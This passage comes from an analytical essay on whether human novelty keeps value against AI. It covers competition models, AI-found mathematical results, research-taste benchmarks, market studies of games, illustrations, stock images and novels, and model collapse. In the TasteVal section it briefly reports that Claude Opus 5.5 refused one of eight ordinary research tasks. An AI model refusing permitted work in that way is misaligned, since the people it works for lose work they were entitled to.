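In his simplest example, two producers choose between an idea worth 3 and an idea worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. If both choose the first, they get 1.5 each, and either could get 2 by switching. Suppose each producer's rival chooses the first idea with probability *p*. Choosing the first idea then earns 3 − 1.5*p* on average, and choosing the second earns 1 + *p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so competition leads each producer to try the less valuable idea one time in five.

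That is still less variety than would be best for society. Expected total value is highest, at 3.8, when each producer chooses the first idea only 60% of the time, compared with 3.6 under competition and 3 if both always choose the first idea. Producers choose the popular idea too often because part of what they earn from it comes at their rival's expense and adds nothing to the total. Raghavan proves that, in his model generally, more competitors or a heavier penalty for similarity lead to more variety, but never to more than is best for society. He also proves that competition always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value.

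Competition can also change which AI model people choose. In the word game Scattergories, players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and they score less if others give the same answer. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%. With enough competing players, most did better with Phi-3.5, because it had many correct answers while Llama's less common answers were often wrong. Raghavan found something similar with four image generators making app icons, as even the weakest kept some users. A developer could therefore profit from a model that looks mediocre on ordinary tests but produces good results that its rivals rarely produce.

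These results are a less certain guide to what developers will do. In Raghavan's theory, producers choose among existing models, and nobody pays to build a new one. The producers all want the same kind of output and do worse when their outputs are similar. Many real customers, however, want a reliable answer and don't mind if someone else gets the same one. That may be why years of competition have not stopped models from converging in Patel and colleagues' data. But a publisher or design agency that sells variety doesn't have to wait for developers, since it can use verbalized sampling or mix models itself.

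Raghavan's producers all use AI, but his example suggests where people might fit in. With two producers, 64% of the time neither makes the second idea, which leaves an opening for a person who can make it. As the number of producers grows, the chance that each chooses the second idea approaches about 40%, so somebody almost always makes it. More competition among producers using AI therefore closes the opening, unless the available models cannot produce the missing ideas at a reasonable cost.

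## Comparing novelty in mathematics and science

The tests described so far depend on raters and embeddings, and both can score odd wording as a new idea. Mathematics has a firmer standard because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. Many able people with different training have also tried and failed to solve the famous open problems, so when AI solves one, it has found something they all missed.

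### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, because each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1 and counting every point's neighbours counts each pair twice.

A shrunken grid does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so in a grid of whole-number points, each inner point has 16 others at a distance of √65, eight for each sum. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, so a large grid has about 8*n* pairs at that distance. Numbers with more such sums give more pairs. The best grids reach *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same would be true even for the best possible arrangement.

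In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Its proof constructs arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Because *δ* does not shrink as *n* grows, even this small value means the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than the old grids by any chosen factor.

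The sums of squares come from factoring in the Gaussian integers, the numbers of the form *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. There, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 into (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying 2 + *i* by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7*i*, and multiplying it by the other gives 8 − *i*, which correspond to the two sums for 65, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². The new idea in the proof is to replace the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries, which produce many more unit distances. OpenAI (2026) says algebraic number theorists knew the necessary tools well but were very surprised that the tools had anything to do with this problem.

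The model combined known tools in a place where nobody had made them work. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The number theorist Arul Shankar, who contributed to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". The two descriptions are compatible, and the combination is what matters for the exploration argument, which holds that varied people will try combinations that AI does not. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, but none of them found this combination in 80 years. Most of them thought Erdős was right, so they probably had little reason to look for a counterexample.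 A belief shared by a whole profession reduces its variety much as an opinion leader does in Karge's voting model.

People chose the problem, but they put little effort into choosing it. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one.

### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a few numbers and return as many new ones, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near a point. If the determinant is never zero, points close enough together land in different places. The conjecture said that distant points must then land in different places too, so the map can be undone.

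In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable. It is a polynomial map in three dimensions whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone with the formula can confirm this by hand. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions but still open in two.

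Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), considers it highly unlikely that the model could have succeeded by trying a huge number of maps. The formula has degree seven, so more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out, while three general polynomials of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians worked out afterwards why the map exists, and Tao's version of the explanation starts from multiplication. Multiplying (*x* − 1) by (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) gives the same cubic as multiplying (*x* − 2) by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 3), or (*x* − 3) by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic thus maps three different pairs to one product. A small change to a pair can't give another pair with the same product, because one can still tell which of the three roots came from the linear factor (Tao fixes the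 scale of the factors to rule out trivial exceptions). The pairs form a larger space, and the difficult part is finding a slice of it that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One type of slice works, but Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

This construction uses more elementary ingredients than the unit distance proof, so it is more striking that people had missed it. A person still supplied the question. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with the prompt and Fable with work that led to the map.

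### Connecting a network at the lowest cost

Given the cost of every possible road between some towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects them all. An algorithm has to look at each possible road at least once, so its running time must be at least proportional to the number of roads. Algorithms that make random choices had already achieved this minimum. Without random choices, the best known method was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build.

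Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three checked, simplified and clarified the AI's argument. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

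As with unit distances, the problem was old and people contributed little or nothing to the main ideas. The result removes a factor of less than 5, so hardly anybody who builds networks would pay for the improvement. Universities and research funders pay for such results, so whether mathematicians keep their incomes depends on what those institutions think they are paying for.

### Do these results show that AI explores widely?

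Bubeck's remark about known tools dates from May. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns optimisation problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In text messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the proof invents a "completely new bizarre code" by a strange recursive construction. She suspects that a proof from a more natural code may also exist. Another result answers a question that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. These results make it hard to maintain that AI only recombines what people have written in ways they would have thought of.

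All of these are successes, however, and nobody has published a matching list of the problems on which the same models failed. The successes show that AI can find results people had not reached, but not that its range is wider overall, and one episode suggests it may not be. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson's first impression was that the two used similar techniques. Different companies' models may depart from human habits and still resemble each other, as they do when they write about time and rivers.

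That resemblance does little harm in mathematics, because a conjecture needs only one correct proof, unlike an anthology, which needs ten different stories. A proof checker can also reject failed attempts with almost no effort. Mathematics is therefore close to the least favourable setting for the exploration argument. Experimental science is a fairer test, since each failure there uses up time and equipment.

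### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI designs experiments. It includes eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. In each task, a "researcher" describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the researcher decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Every researcher uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the results.

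The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed its result. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores, regardless of the computing used, have doubled relative to the experts' more slowly, every 14.6 months.

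An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, whose time the study priced at $119 an hour. The expert would have to work for less than $4 an hour to match Opus 5.5's cost, which gives a rough estimate of the wage ceiling from Restrepo's model.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a Claude model search the literature and sort 540 final submissions by AI models into four classes, from adjusting a published recipe to inventing a new component. None counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so the lack of AI inventions does not show a human advantage in novelty. Of the experts' submissions, 20% adjusted existing recipes, 72% combined published components and 8% altered a component. Combining known parts is evidently the sensible strategy for anyone with 40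 hours of computing and a score to improve.

That score is also the benchmark's main limitation, because researchers in real laboratories seldom have a quick, reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scores, so the second figure understates the model's ability, and four tasks are too few to rule out chance. People were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

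TasteVal has two further omissions that matter for the exploration argument. It compares one AI run with the best individual expert, so it doesn't test whether 24 experts together would try more approaches than 24 AI runs. Its tasks also supply the problem, so they don't test the ability to choose one.

### More papers on fewer topics

A field can become more efficient while concentrating on fewer topics. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, which covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers whose research used AI. It scored 0.875 out of 1 against experts' labels on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They then used embeddings to compare the range of topics covered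 by papers that used AI and papers that didn't.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers published by scientists who use AI | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations they receive | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until they lead research projects | 1.37 years sooner |
| Range of topics studied with AI | 4.63% narrower |
| Engagement between scientists working on related research | 22% lower |

Scientists chose whether to use AI, so the first three rows may partly reflect who adopts it. Ambitious researchers in well-funded laboratories would probably publish more even without AI. The narrowing is also modest, and a plausible cause is that AI tools work best where plenty of data already exists. Much of the study period predates language models that can plan research, so the results mostly show what happened when people chose the questions and used AI as a tool. Research by an AI that picks its own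 questions might cluster either more or less tightly.

The figures still show an incentive problem like the one in Raghavan's model, where producers choose the popular idea too often. A scientist who moves to a data-rich topic and uses AI gains papers and citations, while everybody bears the loss of breadth. Unusual topics may become more valuable to science as fewer people work on them, but in these figures the scientists who leave them get the rewards.

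### Can AI choose the questions?

*TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* test the step that TasteVal leaves out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers would agree with each other on an estimated 77%.

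*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work that human communities in the same areas chose to do. The AI proposals fell well short of the human work. Adding agents helped at first, but performance levelled off well below the human level, even with populations up to 17 times larger. The agents' main weakness was in turning a general direction into a concrete approach, more than in finding the directions that people worked on.

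Both tests score AIs against human choices, so an AI that proposed a better project than anyone in the field would score lower for it. This weakens what initially seems to be the best evidence so far for the exploration argument. The results suggest that a laboratory cannot replace a community of researchers by running more copies of an AI, but they depend on that scoring method. Models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later ones did, even though the later ones might have seen those ideas in training. The newer models may have worse judgement, or they may have moved away from human habits. Either would lower their scores, so the tests cannot show which happened.

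### The Fields medallists' objection

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, they object that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to mean that somebody had developed a new insight, which others would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it. If companies treat the number of solved problems as a benchmark, they can raise that number without producing new insights or making them easier to learn. The medallists also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

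In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on Proofs and Prompts, Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen replies that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. They already rely on human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. He argues that groups of mathematicians could study AI's proofs in the same way.

The results above support the medallists on one point, that explaining proofs is real work. Readers learn more from Tao's account of the Jacobian map and the companion paper on unit distances than from the bare results, and when Aaronson wrote about the 372 results, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. It is less clear that only people can do the explaining. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof impossible to read without AI and got a usable statement of one step by asking Astra. Tao discloses that he discussed the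 Jacobian problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, people have to do the understanding, but a reader who learns from an explanation normally pays for it rather than being paid.

### Who would pay for a good question?

OpenAI ended its unit distance announcement by saying that "People choose the problems that matter". That is mostly right as a description of 2026, but it does not mean that people will earn a living by choosing problems.

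Some choices belong to people because the research is meant to serve them. If a charity prefers a malaria vaccine to a baldness cure, no AI can show that the charity is mistaken. But the charity is then a customer, and customers aren't paid for knowing what they want. A scientist earns money from choosing questions only by finding ones that serve the charity's purpose better than those the charity could find, alone or with AI, and AI might acquire that skill too.

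Choosing problems also takes much less time than solving them. Suppose ten mathematicians each spend a tenth of their time picking problems and the rest working on them. If AI takes over the solving, one person working full time can pick as many problems as all ten did before, so the other nine keep their work only if funders want far more problems. People can also use old lists instead of choosing new problems, as OpenAI did with Erdős's problems. But lists of famous problems run out, and a shortage of good new questions could raise what funders will pay for them.

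Academic salaries complicate the forecast because they pay for several things. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) asks his fellow theoretical computer scientists why society has been paying them. His possible answers include creating knowledge, passing it on, teaching students and solving problems for industry. A university could employ as many mathematicians as before to teach, even if it no longer needed them for discoveries. Steady employment would therefore not be evidence that human novelty had kept its economic value.

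Choosing research questions therefore seems to be something humans do now out of habit, with some evidence that they are skilled at it. A funder could test how much that skill is worth by asking experienced researchers and AI systems to propose projects within the same budget, hiding who proposed each one, and carrying out a random sample from each group. A few years later, reviewers would judge the results, still without knowing who had proposed each project. The funder would also need to record how varied each group's projects were, because researchers who were no better than AI on average might still have proposed the one project that mattered most.

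## Checking whether variety produces work that buyers value more

A company that will develop only one product keeps its best idea and discards the rest. According to *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a pool of ideas is more valuable to such a buyer when it contains more ideas, has a higher average quality, or varies more in quality. Human variety could earn money most directly by widening that spread in quality.

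### The best of many attempts

Suppose that the quality of people's attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. AI's attempts have a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.8, so they are better on average but less variable. The expected quality of the best attempt is

mean + spread × *m*,

where *m* is the expected best of the same number of draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. It is 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

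| Pool | Calculation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human attempts | 0 + 1 × 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 100 AI attempts | 0.3 + 0.8 × 2.51 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 AI attempts | 0.3 + 0.8 × 3.24 | 2.89 |
| 1,000 AI attempts that share half their variance | 0.3 + 0.57 × 3.24 | 2.13 |

When people and AI make 100 attempts each, the best human attempt is better, even though the human average is lower. AI overtakes people if it can make 1,000 attempts to their 100. In the last row, half of the variance in AI's quality comes from something all its attempts share, such as the same reading of what the buyer wants. Making more attempts helps only with the other half, which has a spread of 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57. As a result, the best of 1,000 such attempts is worse than the best of 100 independent ones.

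AI needs about 210 independent attempts to match 100 people, or about 12,000 if the attempts share half their variance. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* cites estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars per idea from people inside a company. At $100 each, 100 human ideas cost $10,000. AI might generate 12,000 ideas for almost nothing, but somebody still has to judge them. The people are cheaper if judging an idea costs more than about 80 cents, or more than about $90 if the AI attempts are independent.

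### What one more person adds

A buyer has no reason to pay each contributor an equal share of the best idea's value. In the example, the 101st human attempt raises the expected best by only 0.0035, about a seventh of the average contribution of the first hundred. The increase is small because someone else's idea would usually have been the best anyway.

The same reasoning applies when a person joins a pool of AI attempts. If the buyer already has 1,000 independent AI attempts, one human attempt adds about as much as three or four more from AI. If the AI attempts instead share half their variance, one human attempt adds as much as about 100 more. If each AI attempt costs $1, including judging, the buyer would pay at most $3 or $4 for the human attempt in the first case and about $100 in the second. Both figures assume that the person's success is unrelated to AI's, which is less plausible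 if the person has used the same model.

The strongest form of the case for human novelty is that a person who is worse than AI on average can still be worth hiring. This holds only if AI's attempts succeed or fail together and human attempts vary widely in value.

### Varied subjects, similar spread of value

A pool of ideas can cover many subjects without varying much in value. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* shows the difference between these two kinds of variety with 200 product ideas that business students wrote in 2021 and 200 that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. All were for physical products that college students might buy for $50 or less. An average of 20 college-age people rated how likely they would be to buy each one.

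The students' ideas covered more varied subjects, but their purchase ratings were spread about as widely as those of GPT-4's ideas. With a similar spread and a higher average rating (46% to 49%, against 40% for the students), GPT-4's ideas also led among the top 10%. When an AI model rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, their ratings barely changed, so AI's advantage did not come from better sales language.

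The human ideas furthest from anything GPT-4 had proposed also tended to have lower purchase ratings. By contrast, Moon and colleagues found that answers in AI's blind spots were about as good as others, but raters in those tests judged creativity and quality, not whether they would buy something. People and AI produced equal numbers of product ideas that scored above the middle on both novelty and purchase intent. Among the rest, human ideas were more often novel but unappealing, while AI ideas were more often appealing but familiar.

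The purchase ratings may undervalue unusual products. If one student in ten would certainly buy a product and the rest certainly wouldn't, its average rating would be 10%, but a company might still make a profit selling it to that tenth. The students also only stated how likely they were to buy, and none of them had to pay.

Companies that want variety can get more of it from AI. Pooling ideas from models made by four developers gave a diversity score of 0.763, compared with 0.773 for the students, a difference that could be due to chance. In another test, diversity also rose when an AI model invented new solutions to problems that students had identified. People may therefore contribute most by noticing needs, although a company could collect those needs once and reuse them.

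### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann ran three preregistered experiments with real payments. The 1,025 participants designed or bought more than 1,600 computer games from July to September 2026.

In the first experiment, 296 people each redesigned three plain black-and-white games, such as one with falling blocks. They sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and played the result between rounds. They then acted as buyers of one another's games. In the second experiment, 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and online content creators did the same design work. In the third, 549 new participants only bought games.

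For the AI-designed games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a standard request to make the basic game more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one message to the same coding agent and, unlike the human designers, could not play the game or improve it afterwards.

Buyers stated the most they would pay to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. They then bought it at a random price between $0 and $1 if that price was below their stated maximum, so they had no reason to understate what the game was worth to them. Designers received the stated amount as a bonus.

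In the first experiment, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for amateurs' games. Professionals' games also trailed the AI-designed ones in the third experiment.

| | Amateurs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall against AI in willingness to pay, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Shortfall against AI in rated quality, in standard deviations | 0.34 | 0.21 |
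| Lead over AI that designers predicted | 9 cents | 17 cents |
| Words of instruction per game (AI: 235) | 60 | 89 |

Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished than the designers' games. The designers had expected to win, but changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Designers who watched the AI work made better games afterwards, but these still sold for less than the AI's.

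Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. But a game that someone plays for a minute may be a weaker test of whether buyers value human origin than an art print that someone keeps.

For the exploration version, the most important comparison is at the top of the price range. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign there that hundreds of designers had produced a few brilliant games that a single model with a single prompt would miss. AI's games were ahead at every tenth of the distribution above the lowest, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

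This does not quite settle who made the best games. In the first experiment, almost every game had only one potential buyer, and in the third, each game had fewer than two on average. A high price could therefore reflect either an excellent game or an easily pleased buyer. Buyers also could not offer more than $1. To find the best few of 1,600 games, researchers would need many buyers to value each one.

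Every human design also went through an AI coding agent, so the experiment directly tests the taste version of the argument, that people give AI better directions than another AI does. It provides less evidence about people who work without AI, and the shared agent may have made the human games more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the tasks took minutes instead of weeks and the sums were small. They expect the results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about science or about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

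### Illustrations on Pixiv

An experiment with a fixed number of games leaves out one of AI's main advantages, the amount it can produce. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) covers this using data from Pixiv, a large website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. In October 2022, the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. It was much less useful for comics, because a character has to look the same from one panel to the next. In November, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new comics.

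Kim and colleagues used this difference to estimate the generator's effect, comparing changes among roughly 675,000 established illustrators with changes among 60,000 established comic artists. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends before the release.

| Outcome for illustrators, relative to comic artists | Change |
|---|---|
| Uploads, all illustrators | −10.1% |
| Uploads, illustrators who advertised paid work | −14.3% |
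| Uploads, most productive 1% | about −15% |
| Uploads, least productive half | about +7% |
| Bookmarks per illustration | −28.5% to −32.4% |

Viewers bookmark pictures they want to keep, and illustrators depend on that attention to sell subscriptions and commissions. The loss occurred even though individual AI pictures were less popular. Among pictures no more than three months old, human illustrations averaged 75 bookmarks a month and AI illustrations 63. But newcomers who used AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators uploaded 1.6. Somewhat less popular work can still take a good deal of attention from human illustrators when each producer uploads about ten times as much of it.

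Illustrators lost more bookmarks in franchises that attracted more AI pictures, which is some evidence that being different from AI has value. Those most exposed to AI began to draw characters from more franchises and to avoid the descriptive tags that AI users favoured. But AI users can move to the same franchises, so the value of being different is vulnerable.

The estimates measure attention and output, not income, and cover only the first six months. They may also overstate illustrators' losses if some viewers switched from illustrations to comics, because comic artists' gains would widen the gap between the two groups.

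### Stock images

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, reports both sales and output from a large marketplace for stock images. The platform announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images, but kept them out of markets for pictures of branded products. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, an earlier version of the study, explain that this makes a useful comparison because branded and unbranded markets had followed similar trends. The platform also charged the same for every image, so AI sellers could not compete by cutting prices, and it labelled the AI images, so buyers knew what they were choosing.

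In the markets open to AI, production rose by 136% and total sales by 82%, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. On these averages, a market that would otherwise have sold 100 images sold 182, including 72 made without AI. The number of artists working without AI fell by 29%. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, since the estimated rise in total sales was 39% in the 2025 version, but in both versions total sales grew while human artists sold less.

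In one version, Goldberg and Lam found that AI widened the range of images, whereas in the other Goldberg emphasises that AI images are heavily concentrated. Goldberg and Lam's maps of individual markets suggest how both can be true. AI images mostly appeared in areas that earlier pictures had not covered and then crowded into them, while people tended to fill the gaps between existing pictures.

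Variety should be worth more here than in most markets, because companies prefer pictures that competitors have not used. Human artists responded by moving into niches. Goldberg and Lam estimate that the artists' sales still fell by about 23% in smaller markets and 38% in larger ones, so specialising may have reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

### Self-published novels

Books are a better test for people, because a novel takes longer to write than a picture takes to draw and a few titles earn much of the money. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 mostly self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 and sold on Amazon. They ran an AI detector on the full text of each novel and matched each novel with its daily sales.

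| | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text detected | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| More than a quarter AI text | 20% | 12% | 10% |

The remaining books contained a little AI text. Books without any AI text made up a larger share of the top books than of all books, the reverse of what happened with product ideas and games. But this lead is shrinking. Books with substantial AI text grew from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026.

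Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. Part of this difference would have arisen without AI, because their sample starts with books released in January 2023 and steadily accumulates older titles that still sell a few copies. A fairer comparison uses only each book's advance orders and first 90 days on sale. By that measure, among books without AI text, revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI books crowding out others, but genres also differ in ways unrelated to AI.

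Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, reach a less gloomy conclusion about authors. Monthly releases of ebooks on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, yet authors active before then did not publish less. These results are compatible because authors can keep publishing even if each book earns less. People who enjoy writing may be especially likely to do so.

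Reimers and Waldfogel also describe publishing as repeated draws from a distribution, as in the example above. If AI books are worse on average but numerous, the hundredth-best new book can become either better or worse. In an early version of the study, they found that the 100 most popular releases per month in each category were no more popular than before, but the next thousand were more popular. The extra attempts therefore improved the middle of the market but not the top. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the total benefit to readers, beyond what readers paid, by about 7% in 2025.

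AI books are less popular on average partly because of who uses AI, so the gap doesn't show that only people write the best books. Inexperienced and less successful authors adopted AI more often. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

### What these buyers reward

Pools of human work are more diverse than pools of AI work in most tests so far, yet people lost ground in all three of these markets and in the games experiment. These findings are consistent if most buyers, like the reader who gets only one of the lighthouse stories, pay for how much they like a work rather than how much it differs from other works.

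Chakrabarty and colleagues found one sign of this in the novels' language. They measured how much of each book consisted of rare phrases that had already appeared in a handful of other books. Such phrases made up 19% of novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes, 37% of self-published bestsellers without AI text, and 42% of bestsellers with a lot of it. Among the AI bestsellers, those with more of these phrases earned more. Fans of genre fiction do not seem to demand much originality in wording, though wording is only one part of originality.

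The best-of-many calculation shows that a publisher looking for a single hit has a reason to value variety. A streaming service that wants something for every subscriber and a research funder that spreads its money across projects also have a reason to value it. None of the experiments or market studies measured what such buyers would pay for a varied collection. Researchers could ask them to bid on sets of ten games, then offer an eleventh from either a person or an AI and measure how much it raises the bid. The difference between the two increases would be the price of human variety, and it could be positive even if the average buyer preferred the AI's game.

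## Judging whether AI developers must keep paying for new human work

Writers who lose readers to AI might still sell their work to AI developers, if developers need a steady supply of new human work to prevent model collapse. Model collapse is the loss of rare content that happens when models are trained on other models' output.

### Why repeated copying loses variety

Suppose a simple model learns a bell curve from 100 samples by calculating their average and variance (the average squared distance from that average). It then draws 100 new samples from that curve. A second model learns from those new samples alone, and so on.

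Samples always lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the variance each model measures is, on average, only 99% of the variance of the curve that produced the samples. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise that average, and in a typical run only about 13% of the original variance is left.

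Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the spread still shrinks to zero. The expected variance stays level only because a few runs with a very large variance balance the many in which it has nearly vanished. The collapse takes a number of generations roughly proportional to the number of samples, so a model that learns from billions of samples would collapse very slowly.

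Words disappear in a similar way. If a word happens not to occur in one generation's output, no later generation can learn it. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs 100 times in the original text is almost certain to survive ten generations, while a word that occurs once has about a 16% chance. The rare content that a varied group of writers is supposed to add therefore disappears first.

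### The experiment that started the worry

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. For every 64-token passage, the model generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and used it to generate another.

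Given a passage about medieval church builders, the first generation of models trained on model output produced text that mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The fifth generation produced off-topic text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

The study also included a second version, in which every generation was trained on a random 10% of the original text along with the artificial text. Performance then fell only slightly, so keeping some of the old data was a cheap remedy.

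### Keeping the old data

Developers keep their data after training a model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping old data affects later models. They used small language models trained on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when the stories generated by each model replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old ones.

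A simplified mathematical version shows why. Each generation adds some random error to its output. If the data are replaced, these errors pile up at full strength, and the total after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. If the data accumulate, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so it shifts the result only 1/*i* as far. Squaring that shift gives a total of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

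which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

| Generation | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with an ever larger set of purely artificial ones, the error still grew, though more slowly, so more data alone does not explain the benefit.

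In these experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" children's stories, so the data that kept the later models stable were AI-generated. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved broad differences such as gender, but the models stopped producing details such as glasses, so a model can have a low average error and still lose rare content.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

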